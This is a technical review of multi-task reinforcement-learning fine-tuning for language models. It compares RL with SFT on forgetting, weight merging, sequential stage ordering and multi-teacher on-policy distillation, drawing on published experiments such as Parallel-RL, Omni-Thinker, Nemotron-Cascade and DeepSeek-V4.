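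They concluded that RL's changes don't disturb each other because they are small and nearly perpendicular. But almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space this large. The cosine between two random vectors with $d$ entries is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.000026 for 1.5 billion parameters, and the measured value is no larger. This rules out strong agreement or opposition between the updates as a whole, but noise could hide a weaker relationship. Conflict in some modules could also cancel agreement in others, as Ding and colleagues found for mathematics and question answering.

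The results show that perpendicular updates can affect other tasks. RL on mathematics raised the science score by 7.6 points, more than half of the 13.6 points gained from RL on science. An update that can help another domain this much could also harm one. These gains came from updates with an average length of only 0.03, so a small update does not necessarily mean a small change in behaviour.

The small share of changed parameters may partly reflect how computers store numbers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) also found that RL left many parameters unchanged, and traced this to bfloat16, a format with so few digits that a tiny change can be lost to rounding. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the model performed just as well, but no parameters stayed unchanged.

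### How advantages cancel the shared part

Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on the fact that GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group:

1. For each response $o_k$ in a group of $G$, let $S_k = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_k \mid q)$, the direction that makes the response more likely.
2. Split $S_k$ into the group's average $\bar S$ and a remainder $\delta_k$, so that $S_k = \bar S + \delta_k$.
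3. The GRPO gradient weights each direction by its advantage:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\Big(\sum_k A_k\Big)\bar S + \frac{1}{G}\sum_k A_k\,\delta_k.$$

4. The advantages sum to zero, so the term with $\bar S$ disappears and only the differences between responses remain.

Suppose four answers all begin "The capital of Australia is" and then name a city. The opening words contribute the same direction to each $S_k$. With advantages of +1.73 for Canberra and −0.58 for each of the three wrong answers, these contributions cancel, and the update changes only the choice of city. SFT on the Canberra answer also makes the opening words more likely. If SFT examples for different tasks all change general habits of phrasing in this way, their updates will overlap more.

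The researchers then bound the average inner product between the gradients of tasks $i$ and $j$:

$$|I_{\text{SFT}}(i,j)| \le M_i M_j, \qquad |I_{\text{RL}}(i,j)| \le V_i V_j.$$

$M_i^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of $S$ for task $i$'s example responses. $V_i^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of the remainders $\delta_k$ within a group. The bounds for SFT and RL both rest mainly on the fact that the inner product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. In the paper's measurements, $S$ had a length of about 7.1 under SFT and the remainders had a length of about 0.01 under RL, so the bound for RL is far lower.

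### Why a low bound does not rule out conflict

A bound on the size of an inner product does not determine its sign or the angle between the gradients. The gradients $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$ have an inner product of only −0.01, but they point in opposite directions, so adding them gives no update. Whether a joint step harms a task depends on how the inner product compares with that task's squared gradient length. Making both gradients ten times shorter divides both quantities by 100, so their ratio stays the same. Common optimisers such as Adam also divide each gradient by its recent size, so short gradients need not produce short steps.

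Zhu and colleagues address the angle between different tasks' gradients in an appendix, under stronger assumptions. They suppose that every response's $S$ consists of one large direction shared by all tasks and a small remainder, so SFT gradients from different tasks have a cosine close to 1. When gradients point the same way, a small gradient step on one task also reduces the loss on the others, to first order. We would therefore expect transfer from SFT, but the experiments found collapse.

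For RL, the same analysis gives a small cosine only if the remainders from different tasks are nearly unrelated. Sampling responses independently doesn't guarantee this, though the researchers argue that it makes the remainders nearly unrelated. If one task rewards long answers and another rewards short ones, their average gradients can oppose each other no matter how the prompts are drawn. The researchers accept that some pairs of tasks will interfere under RL.

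The cancellation itself may also matter less than it seems. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average of $S$ over all possible responses is exactly zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The shared part $\bar S$ is then sampling noise, and it averages out over many groups even if nobody subtracts the mean reward. Subtracting it makes the gradient less noisy but leaves its average direction unchanged. Zhu and colleagues define interference as an average over independently drawn prompts from the two tasks, which depends only on the average gradients, so removing $\bar S$ can barely reduce it. (In their runs the cancellation was not exact, because the model sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens.)

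Experiments also suggest that zero-sum advantages are not essential to reducing forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on science questions with a method that gives correct responses a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0. These weights don't sum to zero, yet the model forgot roughly as little as it did with GRPO. But when the model was trained on both correct and incorrect responses from outside sources, it forgot roughly as much as it did with SFT.

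Chen and colleagues got a similar result with REINFORCE, an older RL method that uses the reward directly instead of an advantage. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, with the average loss on other tasks in brackets.

| New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2 (27.8) | +17.8 (7.7) | +18.4 (3.4) |
| General knowledge | +11.1 (38.5) | +8.6 (none) | +14.6 (none) |
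| Countdown arithmetic | +25.5 (36.4) | +7.5 (none) | +60.4 (none) |

REINFORCE learned much less than GRPO on Countdown, so it had less opportunity to do damage there. On general knowledge, though, it gained nearly as much as SFT without SFT's 38.5-point loss. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference in most runs. Both studies therefore suggest that RL forgets less mainly because it trains on responses the model itself currently writes.

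### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues explain why the source of the responses matters. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science and tool use, and fine-tuned a robot controller to pick up a can. They tried many training settings for both reinforcement learning (RL) and imitation, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old abilities. At the same performance on the new task, RL preserved more of the old abilities than imitation did.

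The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task's prompts. The closest study of this was a small image experiment, in which a network that could recognise digits and clothing learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so there were many equally good solutions. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, which is further reason to doubt that the length of an update explains its effects. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

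Their theorem concerns rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \,\in\, P^*} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $P^*$ is the set of policies the model can represent that always earn a reward of 1. RL therefore finds the correct policy closest to the starting one, even without a KL penalty. This is the principle they call RL's Razor.

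Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" 20% of the time, "It's Canberra" 5% of the time and a wrong city otherwise. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the ratio between the two right answers, giving them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Its divergence from the starting model is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. SFT on a dataset where the answer is always "It's Canberra" produces an equally accurate policy, but its divergence is $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$.

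If this account is right, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its examples stay close to what the model would write. In the image experiment, SFT on the closest possible correct labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as little as RL did. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct responses sampled afresh before each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting in language models, but that sampling them only once, from the initial model, did not.

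The theorem assumes that the model can represent any mixture of two policies it can represent, which isn't generally true of neural networks. It also uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the image experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why staying close on the new task's prompts protects other abilities. Chen and colleagues found that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

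For multi-task training, the restriction to rewards of 0 or 1 may matter most. Once a model always answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, its reward can't rise further, so training can stop at the correct policy nearest the starting model. When a reward model scores poems, some other poem could nearly always score higher, so RL has no similar stopping point and may keep moving the model away from where it started.

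### Adding up separate updates

Zhu and colleagues used their findings to propose Parallel-RL, which trains a specialist for each domain from the same starting model and then adds all the updates to that model:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_K.$$

In another version, the combined model gets a short round of RL on 5% of the original training data. The table shows the average change from the starting model across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

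| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate RL specialists | +9.3 | +6.5 |
| Mixed RL | +8.9 | +5.6 |
| Staged RL | +10.2 | +7.5 |
| RL updates added up | +6.6 | +3.3 |
| RL updates added up, then short RL | +10.7 | +8.0 |
| SFT updates added up | −9.2 | −16.4 |

Adding SFT updates together left the models well below their starting point, while adding RL updates together still improved them. The RL sum reportedly retained about 95% of the specialists' performance, but that figure uses total scores, and the models already reached about 80% and 90% of the specialists' averages before this training. The sum kept about 71% of the specialists' improvement in the smaller model and 52% in the larger one. The short final round more than made up the difference.

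The updates were fairly separable. Leaving one domain's update out of the smaller model's sum lowered that domain's score by 7.1 points on average and raised the others by 0.6. The researchers considered one pair of tasks unsuitable for merging, even though both had checkable answers. When they combined a specialist in games such as Sudoku and mazes with the mathematics specialist, performance fell by 6% on the games and 4% on mathematics. These losses are not much larger than some in the main experiment, where logic fell by 5 points, so there is no clear boundary between tasks that can be merged and tasks that interfere.

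Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, reached a similar result with different models. (The two teams share an institute but no authors.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B specialists in mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, and merged them in pairs. With plain averaging, scores fell by 26% for SFT specialists and 17% for RL specialists. With TIES, a method that discards the smallest changes and resolves differences in sign, they fell by 23% and 7%. (The paper gives 22% and 19% for SFT, but its average for the unmerged SFT models is lower than the five scores imply.)

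RL updates were again much shorter than SFT updates, at 0.78 compared with 6.50 for mathematics. Ren and colleagues found that only 21% to 25% of parameters changed noticeably under RL, compared with 74% to 80% under SFT. Random changes as large as those caused by merging did little harm to the SFT models, so the direction of the changes must have mattered as well as their length.

They also argue that RL updates shrink as the model's success rate rises. With rewards of 0 or 1, the average size of a GRPO advantage falls from 1 at a 50% success rate to about 0.2 at 99%. SFT keeps raising the probability of the example responses after the model has learned the task.

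The comparison favoured RL in one respect, because the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on mathematics, coding and instruction following before RL. The RL specialists therefore already shared some of those skills. On logic puzzles, which this fine-tuning did not cover, the RL specialists lost 24% of their score when merged with TIES and 56% when merged by plain averaging.

### Why mathematics and chat still conflicted

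Cai and colleagues also used a form of GRPO, so training on the model's own responses did not prevent the conflict they found between mathematics and chat. The outcome likely differed partly because their chat reward came from a reward model. GRPO scales up even tiny differences between scores. If a group's scores follow a bell curve, the average size of the advantages stays near 0.8 however good the responses become, so the updates don't shrink the way they do when every answer is right. Ren and colleagues' proof that normalised advantages shrink to zero covers only rewards with a limited set of possible values.

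The starting models also differed. Zhu and colleagues began with models that already reasoned at length, and all four of their domains rewarded correct answers reached through such reasoning. Cai and colleagues began with models that had no prior SFT, and their domains rewarded different behaviour from one another. Chat training had to teach a style of response that earned no reward in mathematics.

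Fixed checks alone would probably not have removed the conflict. Cai and colleagues trained a model on chat, then mathematics, then instruction following. The last stage used a fixed check but still lowered the model's scores on chat and mathematics. The check covered only constraints such as a length limit, not whether the answer was right.

They also averaged the parameters of a mathematics specialist and a chat specialist, a method close to Parallel-RL. The averaged Qwen model scored 59.6 on mathematics, slightly above the 58.9 from training on an equal mixture. On chat it scored only 6.9, compared with 38.0 for the mixture and 47.9 for the chat specialist. Averaging two specialists halves each update, which may account for some of the loss. However, when Zhu and colleagues averaged four specialists, which cut each update to a quarter, their smaller model still kept about two-thirds of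 the gains from RL.

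## Training tasks together, in turn, or apart and merging the weights

Developers have three ways to make one policy do several tasks. They can train it on all the tasks at once (mixed training), train it on one task after another (sequential training), or train specialists separately and merge their weights, as Zhu and colleagues did in Parallel-RL.

### What each procedure involves

In mixed training, each batch contains prompts from several tasks, and each response goes to its own task's scorer. Developers choose each task's share of the prompts, and they usually need one learning rate and one limit on response length that suit every task. A batch also has to wait for its slowest part. Running a program's tests takes far longer than matching a number, so mathematics responses may have to wait for the code responses to be scored.

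Sequential training finishes one domain before starting the next. Each stage can have its own settings, and processors sit idle less because responses within a domain have similar lengths and take similar time to check. Developers have to choose the order of the stages and how long each one lasts. If they change an early stage, they have to repeat all the later ones.

To merge models, developers train copies of the same starting model separately, possibly at the same time, and then combine their parameters by arithmetic. This arithmetic takes almost no compute compared with RL, and developers can choose among several rules for it. Suppose three specialists changed one parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1. Averaging gives +0.17 and adding gives +0.5. TIES drops the −0.1, because the positive changes have the larger total, and averages the other two to get +0.3. Developers can also multiply the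 combined update by a scaling factor, which they tune by testing the merged model.

### Backward transfer in *Omni-Thinker*

Li and colleagues compared all three procedures on coding, mathematics, factual questions and creative writing. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. Fixed checks scored each response 0 or 1 in the first three domains. For writing, a judge compared each response with a reference text and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

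To choose an order for sequential training, they measured backward transfer, the effect of training on one task on accuracy at another. For training on task $i$ and testing on task $j$, it is

$$B_{i\to j} = \log \mathrm{Acc}_j(\theta_i) - \log \mathrm{Acc}_j(\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_i$ is the same model after RL on task $i$ alone. The scores below come from those single-task runs.

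| Trained on | Coding | Mathematics | Factual questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 29.6 | 55.5 | 41.5 | 74.2 |
| Coding | 36.1 | 55.1 | 40.1 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | 29.9 | 56.9 | 37.9 | 74.2 |
| Factual questions | 30.5 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 63.0 |
| Writing | 30.1 | 56.0 | 42.0 | 78.3 |

Training on factual questions lowered the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, so the backward transfer is $\ln(63.0/74.2) = -0.16$. Training on writing raised the factual question score from 41.5 to 42.0, a backward transfer of $\ln(42.0/41.5) = +0.01$.

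To simplify, Li and colleagues then assumed that a task reaches the same accuracy whenever the model trains on it, and that each later stage changes that accuracy by the same proportion as in the single-task runs. If factual questions come first and writing second, the model should end at $51.3 \times 42.0/41.5 = 51.9$ on factual questions and 78.3 on writing. In the reverse order, it should end at 51.3 on factual questions and only $78.3 \times 63.0/74.2 = 66.5$ on writing, so writing should come second.

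With more tasks, the rule is to train next on the remaining task that would be damaged least by training on the others. The resulting order is coding, mathematics, factual questions, then writing. One sentence in the paper describes the rule as starting with the tasks that do the least harm to others, but that would put writing first. Measuring backward transfer requires a separate training run for each task, as merging does.

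| Method | Coding | Mathematics | Factual questions | Writing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with TIES | 34.4 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 51.6 |
| Mixed training | 32.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 | 83.0 | 54.7 |
| Sequential training | 35.4 | 60.4 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 58.1 |

The latest version of the paper reports relative gains of 6.2% (about 3.4 points) over mixed training and 12.4% (about 6.4 points) over merging. Merging did badly mainly on writing, where it scored below the original model. On the three domains with fixed checks, it averaged 46.3, slightly ahead of mixed training at 45.2.

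A poor order can cancel the advantage of sequential training. Two of the other orders that Li and colleagues tried left accuracy on factual questions at 39.0% and 36.3%, below the original model's 41.5%.

For the best order, their method predicted the coding and factual-question scores almost exactly, but its prediction of 78.4 for writing was about six points too low. They attribute such gaps to entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are. Training on mathematics or coding lowered entropy on every task, while training on writing raised it. To imitate these effects, they changed the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are during training. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.1 for writing alone raised the writing score from 78.3 to 82.5. Raising it to 1.2 for factual questions cut their score from 51.4 to 13.9. Earlier coding and mathematics stages may therefore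 have prepared the model for writing, whereas an early writing stage could make factual questions harder to learn.

### Mixing and merging with fixed checks

The gap between mixing and merging nearly disappears when every domain has a fixed way to check outputs. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used GRPO on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. It trained each specialist for 400 steps and a mixed model for 1,000. The table gives the average score on each domain's benchmarks.

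| Domain | Before RL | Domain's own specialist | Merged with TIES | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.7 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 77.3 |
| Coding | 54.0 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| Science | 24.2 | 30.0 | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| Instruction following | 59.0 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 77.4 |
| Tool use | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 60.7 |

Across nine benchmarks, the mixed model averaged 61.2 and the TIES merge 61.0. Simply averaging the weights gave 53.7, so the merging rule affected the score far more than the choice between mixing and merging. Coding was the only domain where the mixed model and the TIES merge both scored below the specialist, by two to three points.

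Mixed training took 10,051 GPU hours, or 58.3% of the 17,230 hours needed to train the specialists and then distill them into one model. That percentage is the paper's headline figure. Merging weights doesn't require distillation, and mixed training took about 64% of the hours needed to train the specialists alone. The mixed run also had half as many steps as the five specialists combined. When the researchers cut each specialist to 200 steps to match the mixed run's total, the merged model averaged only 57.0.

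Training on one reasoning domain also improved performance in others. RL on mathematics alone raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.7 to 58.5, higher than the science specialist's 53.8. Specialists trained on other domains improved little at tool use, yet both combined models did better at it than the tool-use specialist. Skills from other domains may become useful for tool use only once the model has some practice with tools.

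Averages can hide interference on individual problems. The researchers compared the mixed model with the mathematics specialist on 30 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. According to the scores they list, mixing helped on 12 problems, hurt on 9 and made no difference on 9, though their text gives 16, 11 and 3. On one problem the success rate rose from 5% to 55%, and on another it fell from 81% to 58%.

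### What merging preserves

The researchers also checked whether the combined models had learned to solve the same problems as the specialists. They listed the test problems that at least one specialist solved but the model before RL did not, and compared this list with the problems each combined model newly solved. In most domains, the TIES merge overlapped with the specialists more than the mixed model did. The researchers conclude that merging mainly passes on the specialists' abilities, while mixed training leads the model to solve some different problems. The overlap was highest in mathematics for all the methods.

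Merging can still weaken individual skills. A merge of only the mathematics and coding specialists scored 80.3 on one mathematics test, up from the mathematics specialist's 77.7, but 60.4 on a coding test, down from the coding specialist's 65.0. The researchers suggest that a second specialist helps in a domain when it already behaves much like the merged model there. They saw this pattern with one particular cut-off for how similar the behaviour must be, and they leave the choice of cut-off to later work.

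The specialists changed many of the same parameters, so a lack of overlap does not explain why merging worked. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, each specialist changed about 30% of the weights. The overlap between any two specialists' sets of changed weights was about 0.47, where 1 means identical sets and 0.18 would be expected by chance. Where the sets overlapped, the changes pointed in slightly similar directions on average, which makes them easier to combine.

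Mixed training had a weakness that did not show up in the main benchmarks. The researchers showed each model the reasoning from its own earlier attempts, without the final answers, and asked it whether that reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The table shows how well the models did on this test and on a second one in which they saw only the final answer.

| Model | Judging its reasoning | Judging its final answer |
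|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 83.3 | 71.8 |
| Weight merge | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Mixed training | 58.1 | 73.9 |

The mixed model's lowest score for judging reasoning, 27.5, was on instruction following. The test suits that task poorly, because the reasoning may call for three bullet points while the final text contains four. But the mixed model also scored only 76.1 on coding, compared with 95.8 for the merged model. The researchers used one prompt for each test, so other wordings might change the size of the gap. A developer who wants a model to check its own work still has reason to test how well it judges reasoning after mixed training.

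### Merging the work of separate teams

Companies may choose merging because it suits how they divide work. *Command A* (2025), a report from the company Cohere, describes merging at two points in training. Teams first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train specialist models from a common model, then merged them. From the merged model, they trained a second set of specialists on preference data collected in advance, and merged those too. According to Li and colleagues, a final round of preference training then refined the model.

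Each team could choose the amount of data and the training settings that suited its capability. The company tracked 500 evaluation metrics, which would have been much harder to manage in one central training run. Because repeating a merge takes little compute, developers could also shift the balance between capabilities without training again. These advantages would be useful even if merged models scored no higher than models trained on mixed data.

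### Solving for each layer

Averaging, adding and TIES all ignore the inputs that the parameters act on. If a developer adds a coding update to a model specialized in mathematics, it also changes how the model processes mathematics. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by measuring the inputs that each layer receives.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, which is $W_0$ in the starting model and $W_0 + \Delta_d$ in specialist $d$. The merged matrix $W$ should reproduce each specialist's output on the inputs that specialist receives, so the method minimises

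$$\sum_d \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\,\big\|Wx - (W_0+\Delta_d)x\big\|^2.$$

This is a least-squares problem, and linear algebra gives the exact solution:

$$W = W_0 + \Big(\sum_d \Delta_d G_d\Big)\Big(\sum_d G_d\Big)^{-1}, \qquad G_d = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\big[xx^\top\big].$$

The matrix $G_d$ describes how large specialist $d$'s inputs are and which of them occur together. For a layer with a single input, suppose the mathematics update is +2 and the coding update is −1. If the average squared input is 9 on mathematics and 1 on code, the merged update is $(2\times 9 - 1\times 1)/10 = +1.7$, whereas simple addition gives +1. The merged update is closer to the mathematics update because the layer's inputs are larger on mathematics. The formula reduces to plain averaging when two specialists have the same $G_d$. If their inputs lie in completely separate directions, the merged layer can match both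 specialists exactly.

The team tested this on two Olmo 3 7B specialists, one in mathematics and one in coding:

1. Each specialist answered 256 training problems from its own domain.
2. The researchers kept the 175 mathematics answers that were correct and complete, and the 92 programs that passed every test.
3. Each specialist read its kept answers once while the software recorded the inputs to every layer.
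4. The software solved the equation for each layer. This required no gradient steps, and the whole procedure took a few GPU-hours per specialist.

| Model | Mean of five mathematics and two coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6 |
| Mathematics specialist | 59.8 |
| Coding specialist | 53.6 |
| Merged model | 61.1 |

The merged model beat both specialists on average, but each specialist was weak in the other's domain. Using the right specialist for each benchmark would give an average of 62.8, and the merged model kept about 94% of that gain over the starting model.

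Simple addition did about as well as the new method on the easier benchmarks. It scored 92.0 on MATH-500 and 81.7 and 69.3 on two coding tests, compared with 90.8, 84.1 and 67.5 for the new method. The two differed more on AIME25, but that test has only 30 problems, so the evidence that solving for each layer improves on addition is weak.

The result on AIME25 also depended on which answers the researchers kept. A few of the mathematics specialist's answers repeated the same text until they reached the length limit, so they made up a much larger share of the tokens than of the answers. The new method did no better than addition with these answers included, but without them the merged model matched the mathematics specialist when both ran in the same number format. The method requires specialists that share a starting model and an architecture.

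### One domain at a time

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models sequentially, with SFT followed by five stages of RL. The first stage, which they call RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), used a reward model trained on preferences. The next four covered instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. The table follows the 8-billion-parameter model, which has both thinking and non-thinking modes.

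| Benchmark | After SFT | After RLHF | After instruction following | After mathematics | After both coding stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (ArenaHard) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.1 |

Later stages did little damage, apart from the 20.7-point fall in instruction following during RLHF. Wang and colleagues attribute that fall to conflicting rewards on similar prompts, since the reward model favoured responses that people like even when they broke an exact constraint. The next stage more than reversed the fall. They argue that forgetting was otherwise low because RL trains on the model's own responses and because most domains reward similar qualities, such as accuracy. The scores support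 the claim that little was forgotten, but they include no comparison between sequential training and training on a mixture of the same prompts.

The researchers also took steps to keep the stages from interfering with one another. They removed mathematics and programming prompts from RLHF because the reward model judged the answers less reliably than a fixed check. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in had lowered the AIME score by 2%. In instruction-following training, a poor response could still pass the check, as when a badly written summary met a word limit. For the model with two modes, they ran this stage only in non-thinking mode. For models that always think first, they gave no reward to responses that failed the check and added a reward-model score to the reward for those that passed.

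They had first tried training on mathematics and coding before the two general stages, but found that starting with RLHF worked better. RLHF made the responses less wordy and repetitive, partly because the 12,000-token limit penalised unfinished reasoning. This raised the coding score by more than ten points without any coding prompts, and mathematics training then needed fewer steps. Swapping the order of RLHF and instruction following gave much worse results.

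NVIDIA's next model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless put instruction following first and RLHF later. Its developers also trained some domains together when the domains' responses had similar formats and took similar time to check. A distillation step, which used the best earlier checkpoint for each domain as a teacher, recovered abilities lost during earlier stages. Because this step can repair damage to earlier skills, developers have more freedom in choosing the order of the stages.

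### Which task should come first

| Study | Order | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Coding, mathematics, factual questions, writing | Instruction-tuned |
| Cai and colleagues | Chat, then mathematics | No prior SFT |
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, coding | SFT, including long reasoning |
| Yang and colleagues | Instruction following first, RLHF later | SFT, including long reasoning |

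Li and colleagues put open-ended work last, but Cai and colleagues got better results training on chat before mathematics. In Cai and colleagues' scores, chat was easier to damage than mathematics, so the backward-transfer rule would put chat last and predict a chat score of 47.9, the same as training on chat alone. The actual chat score in that order was 38.3.

The prediction fails because the accuracy a task reaches depends on when it is trained. In *Omni-Thinker* the order had an effect in the other direction, as writing scored 84.2 when trained last and only 78.3 when trained alone.

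Both teams found that mathematics training lowers entropy. This helped in one case and hurt in the other, perhaps because the starting models differed, though neither team varied the starting model to test this. The model in *Omni-Thinker* already scored 74.2 on writing, so it had fairly little left to discover, and steadier output may have helped. Cai and colleagues' model still had to discover how to respond well in chat, so losing variety could hurt it more.

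Stages labelled "open-ended" can also teach different things. Training on writing in *Omni-Thinker* made the model's output more varied, which could harm a later stage on factual questions, while RLHF in *Nemotron-Cascade* made the reasoning more concise, which helped with mathematics and coding. A developer therefore needs to know how a stage changes the length and variety of responses, as well as what kind of reward it uses.

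Other settings can matter more than the order. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, doubling the length of the chat stage changed the final chat score more than swapping the two stages did. Wang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 in the first two stages to 1.0 in the mathematics stage, which restored the entropy that instruction-following training had reduced. To isolate the effect of order, a team would have to run both orders from both kinds of starting model, with the same stage lengths and temperatures.

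## Distilling separate specialists into one model

Training a model on one domain after another can damage its earlier skills, and merging the weights of separate specialists produces a model that hasn't been trained as a whole. In 2026 several developers adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which avoids both problems. They train a specialist in each domain, usually with RL, then train another model, the student, to match the specialist assigned as teacher for each prompt. "On-policy" means that the student trains on responses it generates itself, as in RL. In older forms of distillation the teacher generates the responses, so the student gets no training in how to continue after its own mistakes.

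### Matching a teacher word by word

One training step works as follows:

1. The software picks a prompt with a domain label, and the student writes a response.
2. The label selects a teacher. The teacher processes the student's response and gives a probability to every possible next token at each position, without writing anything itself.
3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
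4. The optimiser changes the student's parameters to reduce the loss, while the teachers stay frozen.

The loss is the KL divergence that GRPO uses as a penalty, with the teacher in place of the reference model:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\; o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q, o_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{T(q)}(\cdot\mid q, o_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $T(q)$ is the teacher for prompt $q$, and $o_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. Researchers call this the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

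Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90% and the student gives it 50%. The divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.$$

The reverse KL divergence between student and teacher falls to 0.15 when the student gives Canberra 70%, and to zero at 90%, where the student matches the teacher. At 99% it rises to 0.07, so the student also learns the teacher's remaining uncertainty. RL with a reward of 1 for Canberra would keep pushing the student towards 100%.

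The reverse divergence stays fairly low when a student uses only some of the teacher's options. If a teacher splits its probability evenly between two opening words for a poem and the student picks one of them 99% of the time, the reverse divergence is 0.64, while the divergence in the other direction is 1.61. A student may therefore write less varied poems than its teacher.

Comparing every word in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more takes a lot of memory. A version that needs less memory considers only the word the student wrote, and uses $\ln(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$ as the advantage in the policy gradient. In the example, "Canberra" gets +0.59 and "Sydney" gets −1.61. Let $z$ be the student's score for "Canberra" minus its score for "Sydney", so its probability of writing "Canberra" is $\sigma(z)$. If the student writes "Canberra", the update raises $z$ by 0.29 per unit of step size. If it writes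 "Sydney", the update raises $z$ by 0.80. The average is 0.55, the same as when comparing both words, but the individual updates are noisier.

### Why the rewards stay separate

Developers use each reward only to train its own specialist, so the rewards can use different scales. One team can score factual answers 0 or 1 while another uses a reward model that scores poems near 300. The student's loss contains only divergences between its probabilities and those of the specialist teaching it, not these scores. The divergences have the same unit in every domain and are zero when the student matches its teacher.

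The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this more exact. If a specialist has reached that policy, training the student to match it is the same as maximising the specialist's reward minus the KL penalty, all divided by that domain's $\beta$. If the poetry team multiplies both its rewards and its $\beta$ by 100, its specialist doesn't change, and neither does the student's loss. Each team can therefore set its own reward scale without anyone having to compare a poem's score with a factual answer's.

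The optimiser still adds up the domains' gradients, however, so separate rewards don't stop one domain from dominating the updates.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek (2026) used the method at large scale to train DeepSeek-V4, a pair of models with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. DeepSeek kept most of the pipeline from its previous model, V3.2, but replaced the stage of RL on mixed domains entirely with distillation.

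The domains include mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, and the student has more than ten teachers. Each specialist starts with SFT on data from its domain and continues with GRPO. For tasks without a fixed check, the model being trained also judges answers against written rubrics, and RL improves its judging too. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties and context limits. Distillation combined these behaviours, which are similar to the thinking and non-thinking modes that the Qwen team had found hard to train together.

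DeepSeek says it made the change because weight merging and mixed RL often degrade performance, and matching the specialists' output probabilities largely avoids this. When describing the change, it gives no scores for the same specialists combined in other ways, so the release shows that the method is practical at this scale but not how much it improves on the stage it replaced.

Developers still have to set priorities among the teachers. DeepSeek's loss gives each teacher a weight, usually based on its domain's importance. DeepSeek also compares student and teacher across the whole vocabulary at each position, because it found that the version that uses less compute gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable.

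### Solar Open 2, Motif 3 and Beam

Three other developers published similar pipelines in 2026, with different numbers of teachers.

| Model | Total parameters | Teachers | Comparison at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | More than ten | Whole vocabulary |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | Twelve | Whole vocabulary |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | Seven | Only the word written |
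| Beam | 501 billion | Two | Whole vocabulary |

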